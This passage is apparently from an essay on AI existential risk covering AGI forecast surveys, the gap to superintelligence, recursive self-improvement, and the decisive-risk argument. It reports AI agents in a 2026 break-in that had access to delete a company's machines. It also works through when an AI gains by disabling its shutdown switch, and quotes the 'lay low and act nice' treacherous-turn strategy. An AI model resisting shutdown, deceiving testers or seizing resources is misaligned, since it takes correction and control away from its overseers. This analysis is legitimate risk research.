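The agents' aims also limited the harm. One agent found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but decided not to, because doing so had nothing to do with its task and seemed unethical. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim, or the same agents working for a criminal, might have done much more damage. Even then, the result would probably have been a disaster for one company and its customers rather than a global catastrophe. But the three-stage model predicts bounded harm because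 it assumes early systems are incapable of causing more, and some of these agents held back from damage they were able to do.

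## Using forecast dates for AGI to time the danger

If existential danger begins only when the late stages of AI arrive, a forecast of their arrival also predicts when the danger will begin. McAleese (2022) built an argument on this idea in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, observing that researchers had put a lot of effort into predicting when superintelligence would arrive, but apparently much less into asking which date would be safest.

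### McAleese's case for delay

When McAleese wrote, GPT-3 could do a wide variety of tasks, but he judged its understanding, generality and performance too low for it to be a significant existential risk. He thought that to be a major source of such risk, a system might need the deep understanding across many fields that lets humans carry out long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. To build advanced nanotechnology, for example, an AI might have to understand scientific papers, run experiments and predict how people would react. He expected that an ASI could be capable enough to threaten humanity.

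He then used Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, accumulates for as long as humanity remains exposed to it. A step risk is concentrated in a single event. McAleese treated ASI as a step risk because he expected that, soon after arriving, it would either cause an existential catastrophe or have good goals and enough power to prevent every other catastrophe. Total risk therefore jumps when ASI arrives and then stops growing, which makes the arrival date very important.

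Delaying ASI gives researchers more time to work out how to give it good goals. McAleese guessed that an ASI created in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would reduce this by one percentage point. But delay leaves humanity exposed to dangers that a well-designed ASI could have removed. McAleese used estimates from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, to calculate that natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add about 0.003 per cent of existential risk a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

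The risk from other new technologies is closer to the risk from AI. Ord puts the existential risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for a further group of human-made dangers, or about 8 per cent in total, compared with 10 per cent for AI. Somebody could therefore argue for building ASI quickly so that it can protect humanity from the other dangers. McAleese replies that hurrying would also leave less time to make the ASI safe. He prefers to slow down all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. Ord's figures support McAleese if the other risks are spread evenly over the century, since they would then add up to only about 0.08 per cent a year.

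McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain but says they only need to be right to within a factor of ten, which is reasonable when one side of the comparison is 300 times the other. A bigger problem is that the argument's first step goes straight from GPT-3 to superintelligence. GPT-3 may well have been harmless in this sense, but we can infer little from that about the systems in between. He also counts engineered pandemics separately from AI, although a genome language model that helped somebody design a virus would belong in both categories. If such systems add to the risk, some of the danger from AI comes before superintelligence.

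### Two questions about nearly the same event

Even if McAleese is right about the step, a planner needs to know when to expect it. The sources he consulted gave dates from 2040 to 2066 for human-level AI. One of them, Müller and Bostrom's survey *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent saw an even chance of it around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

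The largest later survey used a more demanding standard. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at six leading AI venues. As in the 2016 survey, they asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, meaning machines that do so in every occupation.

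Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and both excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than humans should also outperform them in all or nearly all occupations. Yet the combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2047 for the question about tasks and in 2116, 69 years later, for the question about occupations.

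Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Only the first question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second came after questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. For a planner, the later date deserves more weight if thinking about a surgeon's actual work makes people more realistic, but the earlier date does if people misread the question.

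The forecast also depends on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated the number of years until each. The others received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecast reached 50 per cent after 17 years (about 2040) and the second group's after 34 (about 2057). Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

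The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2047, though few respondents may have named that year. It reaches 10 per cent in 2027, so quoting only the 2047 date leaves out the chance of a much earlier arrival.

### Later forecasts

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey in the series, from December 2024. An article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the forecast date for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved to 2042, and the date for full automation of labour to 2098. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The respondents answered months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

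The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a survey in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

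The 2050 date assumes that the event happens at all. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, and the chance that it then happens by 2050 is 50 per cent, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 per cent. It would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s, though combining medians in this way is rough. The question is also about agreement among panelists, which, judging by the dispute over Astra, might come only years after the system appears.

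Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They point out that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

| Forecast | Event | Even odds by |
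|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
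| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |

These dates differ partly because they refer to different events. But answers to the same question have also changed a great deal. The date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then fell by 13 years in a single year. A planner who relied on these surveys would have had 38 years left to prepare in 2022 but only 18 at the end of 2024.

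Some evidence suggests that the recent forecasts are still too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80 per cent success rate by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a single measure of software work, so it doesn't tell us how far to move a forecast about every non-physical occupation.

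### A step or a rising hazard

A more accurate date would still be of limited use if the danger began earlier. Suppose ASI will arrive in 2046, and compare two models of the existential risk from AI before then. All the numbers are invented.

In the step model, only ASI is dangerous, so the risk before 2046 is zero. In the rising-hazard model, weaker systems can also contribute to an existential catastrophe. The annual chance, or hazard, is 0.05 per cent in 2026 and doubles every four years. If it rises smoothly, the hazard accumulated after *T* years is

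*H* = 0.0005 × (4 / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/4) − 1),

and the probability of a catastrophe by then is 1 − e^(−*H*). After 12 years *H* is 0.0202, which gives a risk of about 2 per cent by 2038. After 20 years it is 0.0894, which gives about 8.6 per cent by 2046.

A planner who accepts the step model works backwards from 2046. If safeguards for ASI take ten years to develop, the work has to start by 2036. On this model, safeguards that operate only before 2046 do nothing to reduce existential risk from AI, though they may be worth having for other reasons. But if ASI arrives in 2040 instead, safeguards begun in 2036 will be finished six years too late.

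On the rising-hazard model, safeguards are useful as soon as they take effect. Suppose they halve the hazard from that day. The risk by 2046 is then 4.4 per cent if they take effect in 2026, 5.3 per cent if they take effect in 2038, and the full 8.6 per cent if everyone waits for ASI. Waiting the 12 years until 2038 adds about one percentage point of risk, which is a lot when the loss is humanity's future. But safeguards introduced in 2038 still provide about three quarters of the benefit, because most of the danger comes late on this model too. A planner with little money could sensibly introduce cheap safeguards now and expensive ones later.

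The planner can't find out which model is true by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If the hazard were a constant 0.05 per cent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 2,000 years, so a few years without one are almost no evidence that the hazard is zero. Tests of dangerous abilities and smaller incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are more informative, but nobody knows how to convert them into an annual probability of extinction.

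The two models can also be combined, so that the hazard rises before ASI and jumps when it arrives. McAleese says that humanity should speed up ASI if each year without it adds more than about 1 per cent of existential risk. In the example, the hazard passes 1 per cent a year during 2043. By his rule, further delay after that would do more harm than good, provided that ASI would end the hazard and that the delay did not also hold back the weaker systems. A pause that covered those systems might still be worthwhile. Whether delay is wise therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is before ASI, and McAleese assumes that this danger is very small.

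Real estimates for the next few years concern smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, well before most of the dates in the table. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The result is evidence that serious harm may come before AGI, but it does not give an existential hazard for the second model, because humanity could recover from a loss of 100 billion dollars.

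The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that nearly all of its panelists had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who find a danger alarming are more likely to choose a career working on it.

### Three dates in RAND's review

In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues replace the single date for AGI with three. The first is when a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when people use that capability widely in products and workplaces. The third is when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

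The gaps between these dates may be long, as they were with electricity, or short, as with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment, so they warn against assuming that past delays will recur.

They recommend using different dates for different policies. Labour and education policy can follow the economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. Safety measures should follow capabilities, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it. In the July break-in, for example, most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, so a government that had waited for widespread deployment would have missed it.

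Sarma and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion may precede AGI "under any definition". This is a little too strong, because the early language models already met the definition that requires only breadth. But most forecasters use more demanding definitions, and under those the claim is a serious objection to starting protection at the forecast date.

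Sarma and colleagues disclose that large language models drafted most of their review. They directed the work and revised the drafts, in which they found invented references and misattributed quotations. Each co-author checked every citation. The review gives the main dates from the 2023 survey correctly, but some details don't match the sources. It gives 10 to 15 years as the effect of framing one definition in different ways, but the two answer formats in the 2023 survey produced a 17-year difference. One chapter also attributes Müller and Bostrom's standard (most professions at the level of a typical human) to the survey by Grace and colleagues, who asked about every task.

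A third mistake affects the argument. The review says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the 69-year gap an example of its distinction between the first two dates. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility in both questions. Some may have ignored this, so the review's explanation could still be partly right. If respondents followed the instructions, the gap is evidence that expert opinion on a single date is unstable. Neither reading weakens the case for treating the three dates separately.

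### Dates and long preparation

A dated milestone can still help with preparations that take many years. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because one is plausible and would have grave consequences. Similarly, a government can use a range of dates for AGI to identify preparations it would regret not having started.

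Suppose that training inspectors and building secure laboratories for testing AI would take 13 years, so that a government that started in 2026 would finish in 2039. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give an 80 per cent chance of agreement on AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039. Even with a median of 2050, the government would therefore have about a 20 per cent chance of finishing too late, which is a good reason to start at once. As in Turchin's example of the engineer and the bridge, the early part of the forecast is more useful here than the median.

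Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they make the forecast. The AI Impacts surveys don't follow that pattern. High-level machine intelligence was forecast to be 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the expected date moved earlier with each survey. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. This agreement gives some support to the earlier dates but isn't conclusive, because the forecasters follow the same news and may share the same mistakes.

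Because forecast dates for AGI keep changing, Sarma and colleagues also want planners to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans. Their examples are an AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Governments could watch for both without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected in early 2026 that AGI would arrive within one to four years. If they are right, the 13-year programme will finish after AGI arrives even if it starts today, and governments will have to rely on whatever they can put in place within a year or two.

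## From general intelligence to superintelligence: how long the gap would be

Safeguards that come too late for AGI could still be in time for superintelligence if the gap between the two is long. If the gap lasted thirty years, a government could watch how the first AGIs behaved, pass laws and correct any laws that failed, and the three-stage model would serve as a warning system. If it lasted only six months, a government might not have time to pass even one law, so the arrival of AGI would be the last chance to act, and only governments that had prepared beforehand could use it.

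The length of the gap depends partly on definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. The gap is longer by this standard than by one that only requires a machine to greatly exceed the best individual human.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines, and wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The conclusion doesn't follow, because the gains could shrink. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and each gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none reaches 120. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,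 2026) similarly argues that there may be no explosion if new ideas become harder to find, or if research depends on something that AI can't speed up.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides the question into two parts:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a company triples its effort but each gain takes six times as much effort as before, the rate of progress halves. Once an AI does most of the research on its successors, every improvement adds to optimisation power, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast.

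### A simple growth model

Let *I* be the intelligence of the best AI, with *I* = 1 for the first AGI. A common way to model self-improvement is

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*r*.

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *r* determines how strongly current intelligence affects the speed of further progress. In Bostrom's terms, if the AI supplies all the optimisation power, in proportion to *I*, then recalcitrance stays constant when *r* = 1 and grows with the square root of *I* when *r* = 0.5. When *r* = 1.5, recalcitrance falls, so improvement becomes easier as the AI improves.

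The time needed to reach a given *I* is

*t* = (*I*^(1−*r*) − 1) / (*c*(1 − *r*)),

or ln *I* / *c* when *r* = 1. With *c* = 0.5 a year, *I* starts out growing at 50 per cent a year in all three cases. If superintelligence begins at *I* = 100, the gap is as follows.

| *r* | From 1 to 2 | From 50 to 100 | Whole gap, from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 11.7 years | 36 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 9.2 years |
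| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 2 months | 3.6 years |

Changing *r* alone makes the gap ten times as long, yet the first doubling takes 1.2 to 1.7 years in every case. It would therefore be hard to tell the cases apart from early progress, and in the fastest case, a third of the gap would be over by the end of that doubling.

When *r* = 1.5, the formula also gives infinite intelligence after four years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction usually slows such growth in finite systems long before that point, so the model can describe only part of the path.

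More fundamentally, *I* has no agreed unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If *I* is the score itself, this growth is linear, with *r* = 0. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the exponential of the score, which makes the same growth exponential, with *r* = 1. Neither choice is wrong, but "100 times as intelligent as the first AGI" means little unless the scale is specified.

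Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking about algorithmic efficiency, which has a unit. If engineers can train an equally good model with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. They then ask whether higher efficiency speeds up further gains more than it makes them harder to achieve. As in the simple model, the dividing line is 1. Above it, progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

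### The milestones of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to put dates on the gap. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind it, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and sets out three further milestones. None of the four milestones is AGI. For each step between them, the forecast estimates how long humans would need without help from AI or more computing power for training, then how much AI would speed them up.

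| Milestone | What it can do | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | Probably about 4 years, with a 15 per cent chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's job, on the same terms | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
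| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

About 118 years of human research thus fit into 13 months. The scenario's story is slightly faster, with superintelligence in December 2027. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so "about a year" is the middle of a very wide forecast.

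The forecast depends heavily on the speed-ups. The last 95 years of research would take between 17 days and four and a half months at 250 to 2,000 times the human pace. If the speed-ups were a tenth as large, the work would take between six months and nearly four years. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario, grants that AI will speed up research but calls a 2,500-fold speed-up "colossal". Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that they rely substantially on intuition, which seems unavoidable because nobody has observed such machines.

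Their reasoning about the first speed-up is easier to check. They guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If coding takes half the time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes only about twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect some of the additional gain to come from choosing projects more flexibly.

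The scenario's dates have already slipped somewhat. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revised its earlier model in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the group had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, would arrive in mid-2027.

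These grades provide little evidence about the length of the gap, because they cover only progress before the first milestone. The scenario's forecasts for 2026 could be nearly right even if its forecast for the year after coding is automated is badly wrong. In the August update, the group changed its model of that later period to include the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. This makes very fast transitions less likely.

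Kokotajlo's latest estimates also show how much a forecast depends on the measure of current progress. He thinks AI now doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain is the speed-up minus one, so it must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, which puts an automated coder 21 months away. But he treats 1.04 times, a figure from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound on the current speed-up. Starting there, the same calculation gives 44 months.

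### How much AI already contributes to AI research

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026) reports that some apply the term to any feedback loop in which AI helps to produce better AI, and others only to loops that are fully autonomous or make growth faster than exponential. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a useful test: whether a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and whether such gains continue from one system to the next. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a whole laboratory of people, AI agents and automated tests, not only through one program rewriting its own code.

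There is good evidence that AI contributes more to research than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20 per cent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from the same report in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes, but this doesn't measure how much researchers gain from using AI.

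Anthropic has also published an index of its own research and development. Its own models rated Claude as having "led" under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. Yet the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that the index measures shares of working time and that the work Claude leads now takes no time. The other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the whole would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Human review is one example of what slows the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that reviewing it has become the constraint. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is in the middle one of three possible futures, between a stall and full self-improvement, with large gains in efficiency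 while people still choose the direction.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far this is from self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities: the algorithmic progress that research effort yields (about 1), the research effort that each gain in AI capability adds (unknown), and the capability that algorithmic progress adds (about 6.5). The product has to exceed 1, so the unknown quantity has to exceed

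1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15.

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers thought it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To meet the condition over the whole period, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

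Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". They think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure even lower. But 9 per cent is an average, and they think the return is rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, above the threshold. If those points only doubled productivity, it would still be 9 per cent. The calculation is also rough because the engineers were rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

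Better data could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR says in a note that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports that, according to a paper 22 researchers published on September 28, some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if it does, we couldn't tell from the length of the projects whether each new model makes the next one easier to build.

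### Limits of compute, experiments and data

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures, one slow but essential step can hold back a whole process, and physical resources are limited. He thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and he does not find it in Bostrom's defence. The history of other technologies supports him, as Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

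*From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can still accelerate when each improvement takes more work, provided that the amount of work done grows even faster. AI could supply that work because, unlike earlier technologies such as tractors, it could help design its own successors.

Adding more digital researchers would not remove every delay. If an experiment takes 100 days to run, a million researchers still have to wait 100 days for the result. In a 2026 report cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after research is fully automated. In response to the general worry that research gets harder, Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable AIs would choose better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments. This would shorten the wait but not eliminate it.

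Computing power could be a harder limit. Some algorithmic improvements work only in very large models, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* = 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If real AI is at all like this, automated researchers would soon have to wait for new chips and data centres. The profits from better AI can pay for these, which creates a second feedback loop, but a slower one because somebody has to build them.

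An acceleration could also end early if AI is better at some parts of research than others. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, the total falls only from 100 to 50, so efficiency doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt" and consider one likely. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

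Developers may run out of good data as well. They can generate more with AI, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in games, mathematics and much of programming. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether an AI has made a wise long-term decision. Genewein and colleagues call the general form of this difficulty the "Evaluation Problem" and think it could stall self-improvement.

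Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply most directly to these objections in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, with a model that includes several of them. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. An earlier simulation by Davidson gave less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, according to *ASI as the New God* (2024). The two results measure different periods, but the speed in both depends on assumptions about automation that nobody has yet been able to test.

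The objections are strong against an explosion that continues for decades, but weaker against a short gap, which doesn't require an explosion. In the growth model, *r* = 0.5 gives a gap of 36 years when *c* = 0.5. But a company with one AGI could run many copies of it, and if these made research ten times as fast from the start, *c* would be 5 and the gap would be 3.6 years. Progress would slow throughout, as Thorstad expects, but superintelligence would still arrive as soon as in the explosive case.

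### Whether self-improvement has to wait for AGI

Good's machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, but his argument requires only that it surpass them at designing machines. An AI that excelled at AI research could start the same process even if it were bad at bookkeeping.

Narrow systems have already improved themselves in a limited sense. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself. It got better only at those games, not at designing its own successor. A narrow system could start an intelligence explosion only if it got better at improving itself or designing its successors.

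AI research is a plausible candidate, although it is broader than it sounds. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder will already match the best researchers, or come very close. They give a 55 per cent chance that it will lack skills that further training could supply, and a 30 per cent chance that closing the gap will require new science. The missing skill may be "research taste", the judgement to choose promising experiments. The AI Futures Project's August update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

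Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility. The feedback loop needs only the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms, while the effect on the wider economy depends on "broad" ones. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software but hardly change messier work. Such a system could become far better than humans at AI research without ever becoming an AGI.

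A narrow system could discover how to build AGI. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to score well on benchmarks, finds an algorithm that learns new subjects from very little data. If that happened, AI progress would start accelerating before AGI, and the general stage might last only weeks, because the same automated researchers could immediately start improving the first AGI.

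## Existential catastrophe with and without superintelligence

A short gap between AGI and superintelligence is alarming mainly if superintelligence is what would destroy humanity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this possibility, called the decisive hypothesis, with an accumulative hypothesis. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over years, until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

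The three-stage table includes only the decisive hypothesis, in its bottom row. If the accumulative hypothesis is also true, an existential catastrophe could happen without anyone building a superintelligence.

### The premises of the decisive account

The decisive account's systematic form comes largely from Bostrom. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a current and very pessimistic version.

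The argument starts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, people ask an advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. The AI could understand that people object, but if its only goal is the proof, their objections give it no reason to stop.

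Orthogonality means only that bad goals are possible. MIRI argues that they are likely, because developers train AIs by rewarding their behaviour and cannot install a goal directly. MIRI compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but people acquired rough substitutes for the goal of reproducing, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led to good nutrition before junk food existed. An AI might likewise acquire a goal that matches its developers' intentions only under the conditions of its training.

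Some researchers doubt that a superintelligence would keep a harmful goal, and *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) reports the suggestion that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative for game-theoretic reasons. But cooperation is useful when the other side can retaliate or offer something, and a superintelligence might find that humans can do neither. MIRI illustrates this with horses, which people stopped using for work once they had cars.

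*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) names Müller and Cannon (2022) as an exception to the general lack of systematic academic opposition to the existential-risk argument. Müller and Cannon question whether "intelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout that argument. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence means skill at achieving given goals, but if it includes the ability to reflect on goals, a superintelligence might reject a foolish one. The ambiguity is real, but the danger seems to require only skill at achieving goals, since a machine that plans better than humans is a threat whether or not it examines its aims.

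The next premise, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Suppose that an AI has a 90 per cent chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance if somebody switches it off, and that its operators have a 20 per cent chance of switching it off. If it cooperates, its chance of success is

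0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If it could disable the switch without any risk, its chance would be 0.9. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the goal is.

A weak AI would probably fail, however. If the operators catch it with probability *q* and then switch it off, its chance of success after trying to disable the switch is 0.9 − 0.8*q*. This exceeds the 0.74 chance it has by cooperating only when *q* is below 0.2, so the AI does better by resisting if the chance of detection is 5 per cent but by cooperating if it is 50 per cent.

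An AI's behaviour could change completely as it becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. MIRI describes the strategy as "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power" and concludes that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a system will act once it has a real opportunity.

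The calculation assumes that the AI values only one outcome. An AI might instead have a task it can finish by tonight, or give great weight to its operators' instructions, and would then lose little from a shutdown. The agents in the July break-in had no reason to continue once they had a passing score. MIRI replies that companies want AIs for long and difficult projects, which require persistence. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever its opponent interferes, but it keeps playing to win. Yet persistence doesn't have to include resisting shutdown, since an engineer can work on a bridge for years and still go home when the client cancels it. The disagreement is about whether anyone can reliably train an AI to persist without resisting shutdown, and MIRI thinks nobody is close.

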